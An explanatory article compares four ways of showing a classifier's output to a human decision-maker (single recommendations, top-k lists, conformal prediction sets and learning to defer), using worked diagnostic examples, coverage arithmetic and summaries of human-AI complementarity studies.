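# Prediction sets compared with single recommendations, top-k lists and learning to defer

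## Four ways of passing an AI prediction to a person

Classification means assigning a case to one of several categories, such as a diagnosis for a skin photograph, an emotion for a comment, or an entity type for a name in a contract. Machine-learning models do this by giving every possible category, or label, a score. In many settings a person then makes the final decision, and the system's designer chooses how much of the model's output to show them. Designers usually show only the label with the highest score. In the early 2020s, several research groups began to argue for showing a set of candidate labels instead, with more labels when the model is less certain. In another approach, which goes back to 2017, the model leaves some cases entirely to the person. Finding out which arrangement produces the most correct decisions takes both mathematics and experiments, and the answer may well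 differ from one task to the next.

### Two photographs, four displays

Suppose a doctor must choose among four diagnoses, labels 1 to 4, for photographs that patients send in. For a clear photograph, the model gives the four labels scores of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. For a blurred one, the scores are 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. Each set of scores adds up to 1, but in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn against reading such scores as probabilities, because a neural network's raw scores need not match how often its labels are right.

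| Form of help | Clear photograph | Blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 1 | 1 |
| Top-2 list | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| Prediction set (scores of 0.15 or more) | {1} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Deferral | the AI answers 1 | the doctor answers |

A single recommendation is one AI answer, which the person may accept or replace. The doctor sees "1" for both photographs and cannot tell that label 1 is barely ahead of label 2 on the blurred one.

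A top-k list holds the k labels with the highest scores, and k is the same for every case. The list gives the doctor an alternative to consider, but on the clear photograph that alternative scored only 0.06, and on the blurred one the list leaves out label 3, which scored 0.20. The ImageNet image-recognition challenge judged models on their top five labels. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021) remark in *Set-valued classification* that there is generally no reason to want exactly five labels, or any other fixed number, for every image.

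A prediction set is a group of candidate labels whose size can vary from case to case. Here it contains every label that scores at least 0.15, so the clear photograph gets one candidate and the blurred one gets three. The doctor learns from the set's size as well as its members.

With deferral, the system decides case by case whether the AI or the person gives the answer. In older work on "rejection", models abstained whenever their confidence was low, regardless of who would handle the case instead. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the decision to abstain also depends on how well that person would do. In their example, a model that is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma should still answer, despite its uncertainty, if the doctor is even worse at detecting it.

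Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the current formulation. The system has two parts, a classifier that produces a label and a "rejector" that routes the case. The most accurate routing rule passes a case x to the person when

P(person is right | x) ≥ the highest P(label | x) among all labels,

that is, when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the AI's. Suppose the scores above are accurate probabilities and the doctor is right 70% of the time on either kind of photograph. The AI then answers the clear one (0.90 against 0.70) and the doctor gets the blurred one (0.40 against 0.70). If the doctor managed only 30% on blurred photographs, the rule would leave both with the AI, whereas a plain confidence threshold would still pass the blurred one on. In practice designers have to estimate the person's chance from past decisions,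 and they train the two parts together for that purpose.

With a recommendation, a list or a set, the doctor makes the final decision on both photographs, at least formally. Under deferral, the AI's answer for the clear photograph is final and the doctor never sees that photograph. The doctor answers the blurred one without any suggestion from the AI.

### How conformal prediction finds the cut-off

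The cut-off of 0.15 is derived by conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s. The method uses past cases with known answers to set the cut-off so that the sets contain the true answer at a chosen average rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The designer starts with a trained model and n calibration cases, which are labelled cases not used to train the model. The designer also picks an error rate α. An α of 0.2 means accepting that the set will miss the true label in about one case in five. The procedure then has three steps.

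1. For each calibration case, compute 1 − f(x)_y, where f(x)_y is the model's score for the true label y. This number, the nonconformity score, is small when the model favoured the true label and close to 1 when the model was badly wrong.
2. Find the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/n quantile of these n numbers. The brackets mean rounding up, so in plain terms the designer sorts the numbers and takes the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Call it q.
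3. For a new case, include every label y for which 1 − f(x)_y ≤ q.

Suppose nine calibration cases have sorted nonconformity scores of 0.04, 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.93. For α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.85, because (9+1) × 0.8 = 8. The set therefore includes each label for which 1 minus its score is at most 0.85, or equivalently, whose score is at least 0.15. For the clear photograph, the four labels have nonconformity scores of 0.10, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99, so the set contains only label 1. For the blurred photograph, they have nonconformity scores of 0.60, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, so the set contains labels 1, 2 and 3.

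The resulting sets C(X) satisfy

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is a new case and Y its true label. Hullman and colleagues give an intuitive argument for this based on ranks. Treat the new case as a tenth case alongside the nine. If all ten come from the same source and their order carries no information, the nonconformity score of the new case's true label is equally likely to take any rank from first to tenth. The true label enters the set exactly when that rank is eighth or lower (ignoring ties), which happens with probability 8/10. The "+1" in the formula is there to count the new case.

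Even a poor model reaches the promised coverage, but it needs larger sets to do so. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme example of scores that are pure noise, where the sets become random selections of labels, large enough to include the true one at the required rate but otherwise useless. The choice of nonconformity score also affects the sets. The simple score above gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to miss the true label too often on hard groups of cases and too rarely on easy ones. A common alternative adds up the model's scores from the top label down to the true one. If label 2 were the true diagnosis for the blurred photograph, that sum would be 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75.

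### What the guarantee covers

Coverage is the share of cases in which the displayed candidates include the true answer. The conformal guarantee applies only to average coverage. If the sets cover 95% of clear photographs and 65% of blurred ones, and each kind makes up half of all photographs, average coverage is 80%, which meets an 80% guarantee. A doctor who sees the set {1, 2, 3} for one blurred photograph still cannot conclude that it has an 80% chance of containing the true diagnosis. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that make this mistake and describe the sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

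Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful coverage guarantee for each individual case. If exact inputs do not recur, as with photographs, any method that guarantees coverage of 1 − α for every input must include, on average, at least a share 1 − α of all possible labels. With four labels and α = 0.2, that is an average of at least 3.2 labels, even for the clear photograph. Showing all four labels at random 80% of the time and an empty set otherwise would do as well. Guarantees for groups of cases specified in advance are feasible but need more calibration data.

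The average is also taken over possible calibration samples, which matters when the samples are small. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the distribution of true coverage across these samples. For nine cases and α = 0.2, it is Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.12. Roughly one sample in five would lead to true coverage below 70%, so nine cases are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few for clinical use. With 499 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls below two percentage points.

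Finally, new cases have to resemble the calibration cases. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change their joint distribution. If the clinic's patients start using different cameras, or a new disease begins to circulate, the 80% is no longer assured. Extensions for shifting data need either some knowledge of the shift or continuing feedback on recent errors.

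### Why nobody chooses the coverage of a top-k list

A top-k list also has a coverage, but the designer can only measure it, by counting how often the list contains the true label on labelled cases. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) measured it for three tasks in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. With k = 3, the list contained the true label for 95.0% of test images of everyday objects, 94.4% of comments labelled by emotion and 98.3% of named entities in Wikipedia sentences. With k = 1, the figures were 83.3%, 67.2% and 91.1%.

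A designer who wanted 90% coverage on the object images could not get it with either of those two values of k, and k = 2 would give 90% only by luck. With four labels, k can take only four values, and the largest puts every label on the list. Conformal prediction allows finer control over coverage because it adjusts the cut-off. Nine calibration cases allow target coverages of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and several hundred allow nearly any target.

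Chzhen and colleagues show that when no case may have more than k candidates, a list of the top k by true probability misses the true answer least often. When the constraint is instead on the average miss rate and the aim is a small average size, the best selection applies one probability cut-off to all cases. Neither problem is about how often the person ends up with the right answer, which is what matters here.

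### Forced and free choice

A system that displays a prediction set also needs a rule about which labels the person may pick. Under forced choice from the set, the person must pick one of the displayed labels. Under free choice, the person sees the set but may pick any label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, call these the "strict" and "lenient" versions. Cresswell and colleagues use "forced-choice" differently, to mean that participants had to pick one label out of all the possible ones, which is free choice in the sense used here.

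Under forced choice, a set without the true answer makes an error certain. Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, is therefore

coverage × within-set accuracy,

where within-set accuracy is how often the person picks the true answer when the set includes it. Suppose coverage is 80% and the doctor picks correctly from 95% of the sets that contain the true diagnosis. The team is right in 76% of cases, and a doctor who reaches 78% unaided would be better off without the system. A smaller α raises coverage but also lengthens the sets and so makes the remaining choice harder. If coverage rises to 95% and within-set accuracy falls to 88%, the team is right in about 84% of cases.

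Forced choice can also cause harm in individual cases even when it helps on average. Suppose the true diagnosis for the clear photograph is label 2 and the doctor would have recognised it. The set is {1}, so the doctor has to give the wrong answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, treat such cases as harm and try to limit how often they occur. Because the set for the clear photograph has only one label, the decision is in effect automated.

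Free choice lets the doctor recover label 2, but it also lets the doctor choose a label outside a set that contains the true one, so the result depends on how well the doctor judges when to trust the set. Empty sets need a separate rule. They cannot occur with four labels and a cut-off of 0.15, because the top label always scores at least 0.25, but a cut-off of 0.50 would leave the blurred photograph with no candidates. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez suggest letting the person choose from all the labels when the set is empty, because an empty set cannot contain the true label.

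### Benchmarks and fair comparisons

A claim that a form of help works must be checked against at least two baselines, the person's accuracy without help and the AI's accuracy if its top label were taken as the decision. Complementarity means that the team is more accurate than both. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write this as two inequalities, P(team right) > P(AI right) and P(team right) > P(person right), and a study that measures only one of them cannot establish complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that complementarity is a yes-or-no property of a team on a particular task and dataset, so a team may have it on one collection of photographs but not on another.

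People often make better decisions with an AI's help than without it, but still do worse than the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) collected earlier studies in which AI help with explanations had improved people's decisions. In one, people spotted fake reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. None of the studies in the paper's table achieved complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

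*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those cases the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 standard deviations. The same team's earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found gaps in the same directions with mostly non-generative systems. Both reviews cover many kinds of task and help, so they do not rank the four forms. They suggest that even the best of the four could do worse than the AI alone, and that most experiments would not reveal it.

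Accuracy is a limited measure because it gives a missed melanoma and a missed case of psoriasis the same weight, while doctors would consider the missed melanoma worse.

A comparison between forms of help should use the same model throughout, since otherwise an improvement due to a better model could be credited to the display. It should also use the same cases, drawn in the same way as the calibration cases. Cresswell and colleagues criticise a 2022 experiment by Babbar and colleagues because the experimenters picked images by hand to highlight those where the AI's top answer was wrong or where their own method gave smaller sets. This selection voids the coverage guarantee.

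A comparison should state the coverage of every form of help and match coverage where possible. Cresswell and colleagues first measured how often the top-3 list missed the true label on the calibration cases, then used that miss rate as α for the conformal sets. On new cases the match was good but not exact. In the emotion task, the lists covered 94.4% and the sets 91.8%. Sets can be matched to a single recommendation in the same way, using the AI's accuracy as the recommendation's coverage, but they would typically hold only about one label on average, and some could be empty. Sets that regularly offer alternatives will usually have higher coverage than the single recommendation, and a comparison should then state both figures.

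The last item to record is whether people saw the model's scores. Cresswell and colleagues withheld both the scores and the ranking of the labels, while Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's confidence next to its recommendation. A "1" alone and a "1" marked 40% both count as a single recommendation, but they help the doctor with the blurred photograph in different ways.

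## When the best prediction set must match or beat every alternative

One argument for prediction sets is purely mathematical. If the person must choose from the set, a designer can reproduce other forms of help by picking a suitable set. A set with one label imposes the AI's answer, a set with every label leaves the case to the person, and a set with the top k labels is a top-k list. The best set for each case therefore cannot do worse than any of these. The argument is valid, but designers seldom know which set is best, and conformal prediction does not search for it. Forced choice from a set also cannot reproduce a recommendation that the person may override.

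### The containment argument

Let g(S, x) be the probability that the person picks the true label for case x when they must choose from the set S.

- If S holds only the AI's top label, the person has no choice, and g is the AI's chance of being right.
- If S holds every label, it rules nothing out. As long as the person behaves as they would without help, g is their unaided accuracy on that case.
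- If S holds the AI's top k labels, g is the accuracy of a forced top-k list.

Now let S*(x) be whichever set has the highest g for case x. By definition g(S*(x), x) is at least as high as g for any other set, and averaging over cases preserves the inequality:

average of g(S*(x), x) ≥ average of g(S(x), x), for any rule S(x) that assigns sets to cases.

Deferral amounts to such a rule because it assigns one label to the cases the AI keeps and all the labels to the cases the person gets. For the blurred photograph, deferring to a doctor who is right 70% of the time gives 70% accuracy. If the AI's scores are accurate probabilities, the set {1, 2, 3} contains the true diagnosis with probability 0.95 (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.20). Showing this set is better than deferral if the doctor picks the true diagnosis more than about 74% of the time when the set contains it (0.70/0.95). Otherwise, the designer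 can show all four labels and match deferral.

In their 2022 paper, Straitouri and colleagues remark that the best conformal sets and the best division of cases between AI and person may coincide. This happens when every set contains either one label or all of them. A task with only two labels has no other non-empty sets, so a forced-set system is a deferral system.

Tasks with more labels allow sets of intermediate size, but these help only some people. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes. An expert verifier always finds the true label if the set contains it, and a random guesser picks any label in the set with equal probability. The verifier should see all the labels, since leaving one out can only cause errors. The guesser should see only the AI's top label, because the chance that a random pick from several labels is right is the average of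 their probabilities, which cannot exceed the highest. A set of intermediate size can beat both the AI and the person only when the person knows something the AI does not, but not enough to solve the case from the full list.

The argument assumes that the person must pick from the set, and that people who see all the labels do as well as they would unaided. It also assumes that the designer can show any set for any case and knows g well enough to find the best one. It counts only accuracy and ignores the person's time. The comparison with deferral also assumes that both systems use the same classifier. Joint training with a rejector lets a deferral system's classifier specialise in the cases it keeps, so a set system built on a different classifier may not match it.

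### A best set without the AI's top label

De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, give an example in which the best set is a surprising one. A case has three possible labels, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the AI's scores equal these probabilities. A confusion matrix, which records how often the person picks each label for each true label, describes the person's unaided choices:

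| True label | Picks 1 | Picks 2 | Picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |

This person cannot recognise label 1 when it is correct, often picks it when another label is correct, and never confuses labels 2 and 3. When a set removes some labels, the model rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The accuracy of each set can then be calculated directly.

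- {1}: the person must pick label 1, which is right with probability 0.40.
- {1, 2}: if label 1 is true, the person picks it half the time, and if label 2 is true, 60% of the time. Accuracy is 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.41.
- {1, 2, 3}: accuracy is 0.40 × 1/3 + 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.60, or about 0.49. This is also the person's unaided accuracy.
- {2, 3}: the person always picks correctly between these two, so accuracy is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

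The best set leaves out the label the AI scores highest. Its coverage is only 60%, the lowest of the four apart from {1}, but its within-set accuracy is 100%. No top-k list or conformal method that ranks labels by the AI's scores can match it, because such a conformal method can only produce the empty set, {1}, {1, 2} or {1, 2, 3}. Deferral would give this case to the person and reach 0.49.

A doctor might still object to {2, 3} because in 13% of such cases (0.40 × 1/3), it excludes label 1 when the doctor alone would have correctly picked it. But the set corrects the doctor's answer in 24% of cases. Straitouri and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on harm, show how to estimate the rate of harm from unaided decisions. They assume that removing wrong labels never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one. Harm then occurs exactly when the person would have been right alone and the set omits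 the true label. If a clinic capped harm at 10% of cases of this kind, it would have to show all three labels and accept 49% accuracy, since every smaller set exceeds the cap.

### Searching for the best set

A designer can check all seven non-empty sets of three labels, but 20 labels give more than a million sets, and several hundred labels give too many for anyone to check. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of labels unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

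Their proof translates the clique problem, which is known to be hard, into a choice of labels. The clique problem is to decide whether a network contains k points that are all connected to one another. Suppose each point is a label, all labels are equally likely, and the person never confuses two connected labels but is equally likely to pick the true label or any label not connected to it. If a set of k labels forms a clique, the person identifies each of them perfectly, and accuracy is k divided by the total number of labels. No set can reach that accuracy unless the network contains a clique of that size, so a method that always finds the best set would also solve the clique problem. The same construction also rules out a general method for approximating the best set to within any factor smaller than the number of labels.

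The difficulty remains even if the designer knows the label probabilities and the person's confusions exactly, because it comes from how labels interact. In a variant of the three-label example, when label 1 is true, the person picks it only 20% of the time and picks labels 2 and 3 40% of the time each. Accuracy is 0.40 for {1}, drops to 0.34 for {1, 2}, and rises to 0.44 for all three. A search that stopped as soon as an added label lowered accuracy would never reach the full set.

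De Toni and colleagues therefore propose a greedy method. It ranks the labels by the AI's scores and runs one round for each k. In round k it considers only the top k labels, starts from an empty set, and keeps adding whichever label gives the highest estimated accuracy until all k are in. It then returns the best set it has seen in any round. The estimate for a set S is

ĝ(S, x) = sum over labels y in S of f(x)_y × C_yy / (sum of C_y′y over labels y′ in S),

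where f(x)_y is the AI's score for label y, and C_y′y is how often the unaided person picks y′ when y is true.

The method guarantees that, for every case, its set has an estimated accuracy at least as high as that of any conformal set that follows the AI's ranking. Round k always ends with the top k labels, so the method checks every set that such a conformal predictor could produce. These sets range from the top label alone to the full set of labels, so the guarantee also covers every top-k list and deferral. Because the guarantee is about the estimate ĝ, real accuracy may differ if the scores are poor probabilities or people choose differently from the model.

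The guarantee also doesn't limit how far the greedy set can fall short of the best one. In the example above, the method returns {1, 2, 3}, although the best set is {2, 3}. This happens because the estimated accuracy of a single label is its score, so every round that considers label 1 adds it first, and the method never removes a label. For the same reason, the method always keeps the AI's top label (ties aside), so it can't find a best set that leaves this label out. Such cases may be rare in practice, since the greedy method did as well as an exhaustive search in the paper's simulations.

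### One cut-off for every case

Conformal prediction applies one cut-off to all cases instead of searching for the best set. The cut-off depends on the AI's scores and the true labels, but not on what the person knows. A small example shows that conformal prediction can therefore do worse than deferral.

Suppose a task has two labels and two equally common kinds of case. For both kinds, the AI's scores for the labels are 0.6 and 0.4, which are accurate probabilities. An unaided person is right 50% of the time on the first kind and 95% on the second. Because the scores are the same, any cut-off produces the same set for both kinds. If that set holds only the top label, accuracy is 60%. If it holds both labels, or is empty and people may choose freely, accuracy is the average of 50% and 95%, which is 72.5%. A deferral system that can tell the two kinds apart leaves the first to the AI and gives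 the second to the person, which yields (60% + 95%)/2 = 77.5%.

The best sets do as well as deferral, as the containment argument requires. They show one label for the first kind of case and both for the second, so their coverage is (0.60 + 1)/2 = 80%. A conformal method that breaks ties at random could also reach 80% coverage by showing both labels for a random half of all cases. Its accuracy would be 0.6625, the average of 0.60 and 0.725, which is more than 11 points below that of the best sets, even though the two systems have the same coverage and average set size.

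Separate cut-offs for the two kinds of case would solve the problem in this example, but to choose them the designer needs to know how well people do on each kind, which a rejector learns from past decisions. The greedy method has the same weakness if it uses one confusion matrix for all cases. If the person's overall accuracy is 72.5% for either true label, the method estimates an accuracy of 60% when it shows only the top label and 72.5% when it shows both, so it always shows both. Straitouri and colleagues also tried a choice model that distinguishes levels of difficulty, which would help if one kind of case is harder for the person than the other and the designer can measure that difficulty.

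Tuning a single cut-off gives a weaker form of dominance. In the version that Straitouri and colleagues use in their work on harm, the cut-off ranges from a setting where every set holds only the top label to one where every set holds all the labels. The best setting therefore does at least as well as giving every case to the AI or every case to the person. Only lists of fixed length, sets that skip a label, and schemes that divide the cases between the AI and the person can beat it.

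Finding the best setting from limited data is also difficult. The method in Straitouri and colleagues' 2022 paper estimates the person's accuracy at every possible cut-off, subtracts a margin for statistical error, and picks the cut-off with the highest result. With 1,200 cases for estimation and 95% confidence, their formula guarantees only that the chosen cut-off is within about 13 percentage points of the best one. They describe this bound as conservative, and it depends on their model of the person's choices being right. Tuning α on the calibration cases also voids the usual coverage guarantee, which requires α to be chosen independently of those cases, so the method uses a version that holds with high probability for the particular calibration sample.

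### Recommendations that the person may override

When a person must choose from the prediction set, no set is equivalent to a single recommendation that they may reject. A set containing only the AI's answer gives them no way to reject it, while the full set allows every label but does not show which one the AI prefers. The containment argument therefore does not cover recommendations that can be rejected, and they must be compared with prediction sets directly.

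Let p be the AI's accuracy. Let a be how often the person's final answer is right when the AI is right, and r how often it is right when the AI is wrong. Team accuracy with the recommendation is

p·a + (1 − p)·r.

For a forced set with coverage c and within-set accuracy s, team accuracy is c·s. The set wins if

c·s > p·a + (1 − p)·r.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, people keep 95% of its right answers, and they correct 30% of its wrong ones. With the recommendation, the team is right in 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 82% of cases. A set with 95% coverage does better only if within-set accuracy exceeds 0.82/0.95, or about 86.3%. Any set needs coverage above 82% to do better, because within-set accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

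Even the best forced sets can lead to less accurate decisions than a recommendation. Suppose that in a two-label task the AI is right 80% of the time, and a person is certain and correct in half the cases but has no idea in the other half. By guessing when unsure, the person would be right 75% of the time without help. Suppose also that the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's certainty, and that the system cannot tell when the person is certain. The best forced set then contains only the AI's answer, which gives 80% accuracy. With a recommendation, the person can use their own answer when certain and the AI's when not, and is right in 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 90% of cases. The forced set is less accurate because it prevents the person from overriding the AI when they are certain it is wrong.

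Few people judge their own knowledge so well, which is the main reason Straitouri, Gomez Rodriguez and others give for forced choice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured how people respond to recommendations in ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people's first judgement, they mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. They adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

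These rates are not a and r, because they apply only to disagreements. The AI's answer differed from the person's and was right in 21% of all cases, and differed and was wrong in 13%. If people never abandoned an answer that the AI shared, then a was about 0.82 and r about 0.45, and the team was right roughly 74% of the time, less often than the AI alone. To match the team, a forced set with 95% coverage would need a within-set accuracy of only about 77%. The conversion is rough because it combines rounded averages over very different datasets. It also comes from two-option decisions, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. With ten options, nine remain after a rejection, so r would probably be lower.

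The values of a and r may also change with the AI's accuracy. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which clinicians tended to stop correcting the AI's errors when it was much more accurate than they were. A better AI raises p but may lower r, so a designer cannot apply a value of r measured with a weak model to a strong one.

Berger and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides if the two disagree. Averaged over the datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The containment argument doesn't cover this arrangement either, this time because a forced set uses one person's judgement only once. Even the best set therefore isn't guaranteed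 to match or beat a system that collects more judgements.

### Free choice and top-k lists

Under free choice, the person can still be right when the set omits the true label. Let e be how often that happens. Team accuracy becomes

c·s + (1 − c)·e.

In the example with the 82% recommendation, suppose e is 0.30. A free-choice set with 95% coverage gains 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5 points from the cases it misses, so the within-set accuracy it needs falls from 86.3% to 84.7%. But s may be lower under free choice, because people sometimes choose an answer outside a set that contains the truth. A drop in s of more than 1.6 points cancels the gain at 95% coverage, compared with more than 7.5 points at 80% coverage. Free choice is therefore more valuable when sets often miss the truth, although forced choice did better in the experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez.

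An overridable recommendation is a free-choice set with one label, so the same formula applies, with c = p, s = a and e = r. By a second containment argument, a designer who can choose the best free-choice set for each case cannot do worse than a recommendation, a free-choice top-k list or the unaided person. But the designer can do worse than the AI alone or deferral, because under free choice the person can always replace the AI's answer with a wrong one. To be sure of matching every alternative, the designer would have to choose both the set and whether to use forced or free choice for each case.

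The same formulas can be used to compare sets with top-k lists. If both have coverage c and the person must choose from them, accuracy is c times within-set accuracy, so the display from which people choose better gives higher accuracy. If coverage differs, the display with lower coverage needs higher within-set accuracy to match the other. In Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task, coverage was 91.8% for the sets and 94.4% for the lists. With forced choice, if people picked correctly from 80% of the lists that contained the truth, they would need to pick correctly from more than 82.3% of the sets that contained it for the sets to do better. With free choice, accuracy also depends on e, how often people are right when the display misses the truth. This can differ between sets and lists because they may miss different cases. A set that misses the truth is often a short one on which the AI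 was confidently wrong, and a person may be less inclined to look elsewhere. At 95% coverage, though, a 20-point difference in e affects accuracy only about as much as a one-point difference in s, the within-set accuracy.

The theoretical case for sets over lists concerns coverage, or how often they contain the true label. *Classification Under Ambiguity* (Lorieul, Joly and Shasha, 2021) compares top-K lists with sets of varying size that contain K labels on average. If the designer knows the true label probabilities, the best sets omit the true label no more often than the lists do. The two tie exactly when a single probability cut-off separates the Kth most probable label from the next one in practically every case. In one example with six labels, a third of the cases certainly have label A, a third are equally likely to be B or C, and a third are equally likely to be D, E or F. Sets containing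 every possible label for each case have two labels on average and never omit the true one. Top-2 lists omit it in a third of the cases of the last type, or 1/9 of all cases.

How this affects team accuracy depends on the person:

| Person | Varying sets | Top-2 lists |
|---|---|---|
| Expert verifier | 100% | 89% |
| Random guesser | 61% | 44% |
| Perfect with two labels, guesses among three | 78% | 89% |

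The person in the last row does better with lists because the two-label list turns a hard three-way choice into an easy two-way one, although it omits the true label in a third of those cases. This is consistent with what Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call monotonicity, the assumption that removing wrong labels from a set never makes the choice harder. Under that assumption, choosing from a smaller set is at least as easy as choosing from a larger one on the same case, as long as both contain the true label. This doesn't determine whether varying sets or lists are better overall, because the sets are shorter than the lists on some cases and longer on others.

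### When a shortlist improves on both partners

A person choosing from an AI's shortlist can do better than either would alone, even if the two are equally accurate and the AI chooses the labels without taking the person into account. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, model an AI that ranks n items and shows its top k, and a person who picks whichever of these is highest in their own ranking. Both rankings contain random errors that follow the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to exp(−φ·d), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ is the ranker's accuracy. They prove that if the two rankings are independent and equally accurate, a person choosing from a shortlist of two picks the best item more often than either the person or the AI would alone.

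The gain can be small. With three items and φ = 1 for both, the person and the AI each rank the right item first 66.5% of the time. The AI's top two include the right item 91.0% of the time. When they do, the person picks it 76.1% of the time, so the team is right 69.3% of the time overall.

When the person and the AI differ in accuracy, the benefit of a shortlist depends on which of them is better. For three items and a shortlist of two, Donahue and colleagues show that a person can gain from a noticeably weaker AI. Someone who is right 74.3% of the time alone still benefits, though barely, from an AI that is right 66.5% of the time. If the AI is the stronger partner, the shortlist helps only when the accuracy gap is much smaller. When the person is right 66.5% of the time and the AI 70.6%, the shortlist already does slightly worse than the AI alone. The AI's accuracy matters mainly for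 getting the right item onto the list, which a good AI almost always does, while the person's accuracy determines whether that item is then chosen.

The results change if the AI's ranking influences the person. In the extreme case, the person treats the AI's order as the truth and adds their own random errors to it. Donahue and colleagues prove that the team then does worse than the AI alone, for any list shorter than the full set of items and any levels of accuracy. In simulations with weaker influence, shortlists could still help, particularly those with fewer items. The risk of such influence is a reason to display the labels in an order unrelated to their scores, although a similar problem would arise if people made the same errors as the AI for other reasons.

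Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, use the same kind of model to study which wrong items should appear on the list with the right one. In their example, Alice chooses among three routes, and 10% of the time she mistakes the second-best for the best. If a map application shows her only the best and the worst, she always chooses correctly. In general, when only the best item has any value, the most helpful AI ranks that item first and the others in the reverse of the person's order, so that the wrong item the person is most likely to choose is the least likely to appear. In the three-item example with φ = 1, reversing the AI's order for the two wrong items raises team accuracy from 69.3% to 74.0%. The whole improvement comes from within-set accuracy, because the AI alone is still right 66.5% of the time and the shortlist still includes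 the right item 91.0% of the time.

The set {2, 3} in De Toni and colleagues' example also avoids putting labels that the person confuses together. Classification is harder than choosing Alice's routes, however, because the AI has to choose a set without access to the true label. It has to weigh the confusions that would arise for each possible true label, and avoiding them may mean dropping a label that could well be right.

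### How well the premises hold

The weakest premise is that designers know how people choose. Straitouri et al. and De Toni et al. estimate choices from a confusion matrix of unaided decisions, and assume that removing a label leaves the relative chances of choosing the others unchanged. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and experiments since the 1970s have found many violations of it.

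In the three-label example, the conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. When label 2 is true, the unaided person wrongly picks label 1 in 40% of cases. Once {2, 3} removes label 1, the model predicts that all of these picks move to label 2, because the person never chose label 3. But someone who wrongly favoured label 1 may not know which of the other two is right. If all of these picks moved to the wrong label, the accuracy of {2, 3} would be 36%, below both the AI and the unaided person. If they were split evenly, it would be 48%, just below the 49% that the person achieves alone. The set beats the unaided person only if more than about 56% of these picks move to the true label.

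Designers can avoid a choice model by learning from people who use the system. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez do this for classification, where monotonicity lets them infer from one decision what the person would have done with some smaller or larger sets. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to decisions made in sequence. Its system scores the possible actions and lets the person choose among those that score within ε of the best. At ε = 0 the AI essentially decides, and at ε = 1 the person has every option. An algorithm tests values of ε, focusing on the more promising ones. In a wildfire-containment game with 1,600 participants, people who used the system scored about 30% higher than people on their own and over 2% higher than the AI alone. This result demonstrates the weaker dominance of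 a tuned cut-off with real people. It required many rounds of play with immediate scores, whereas a clinic may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

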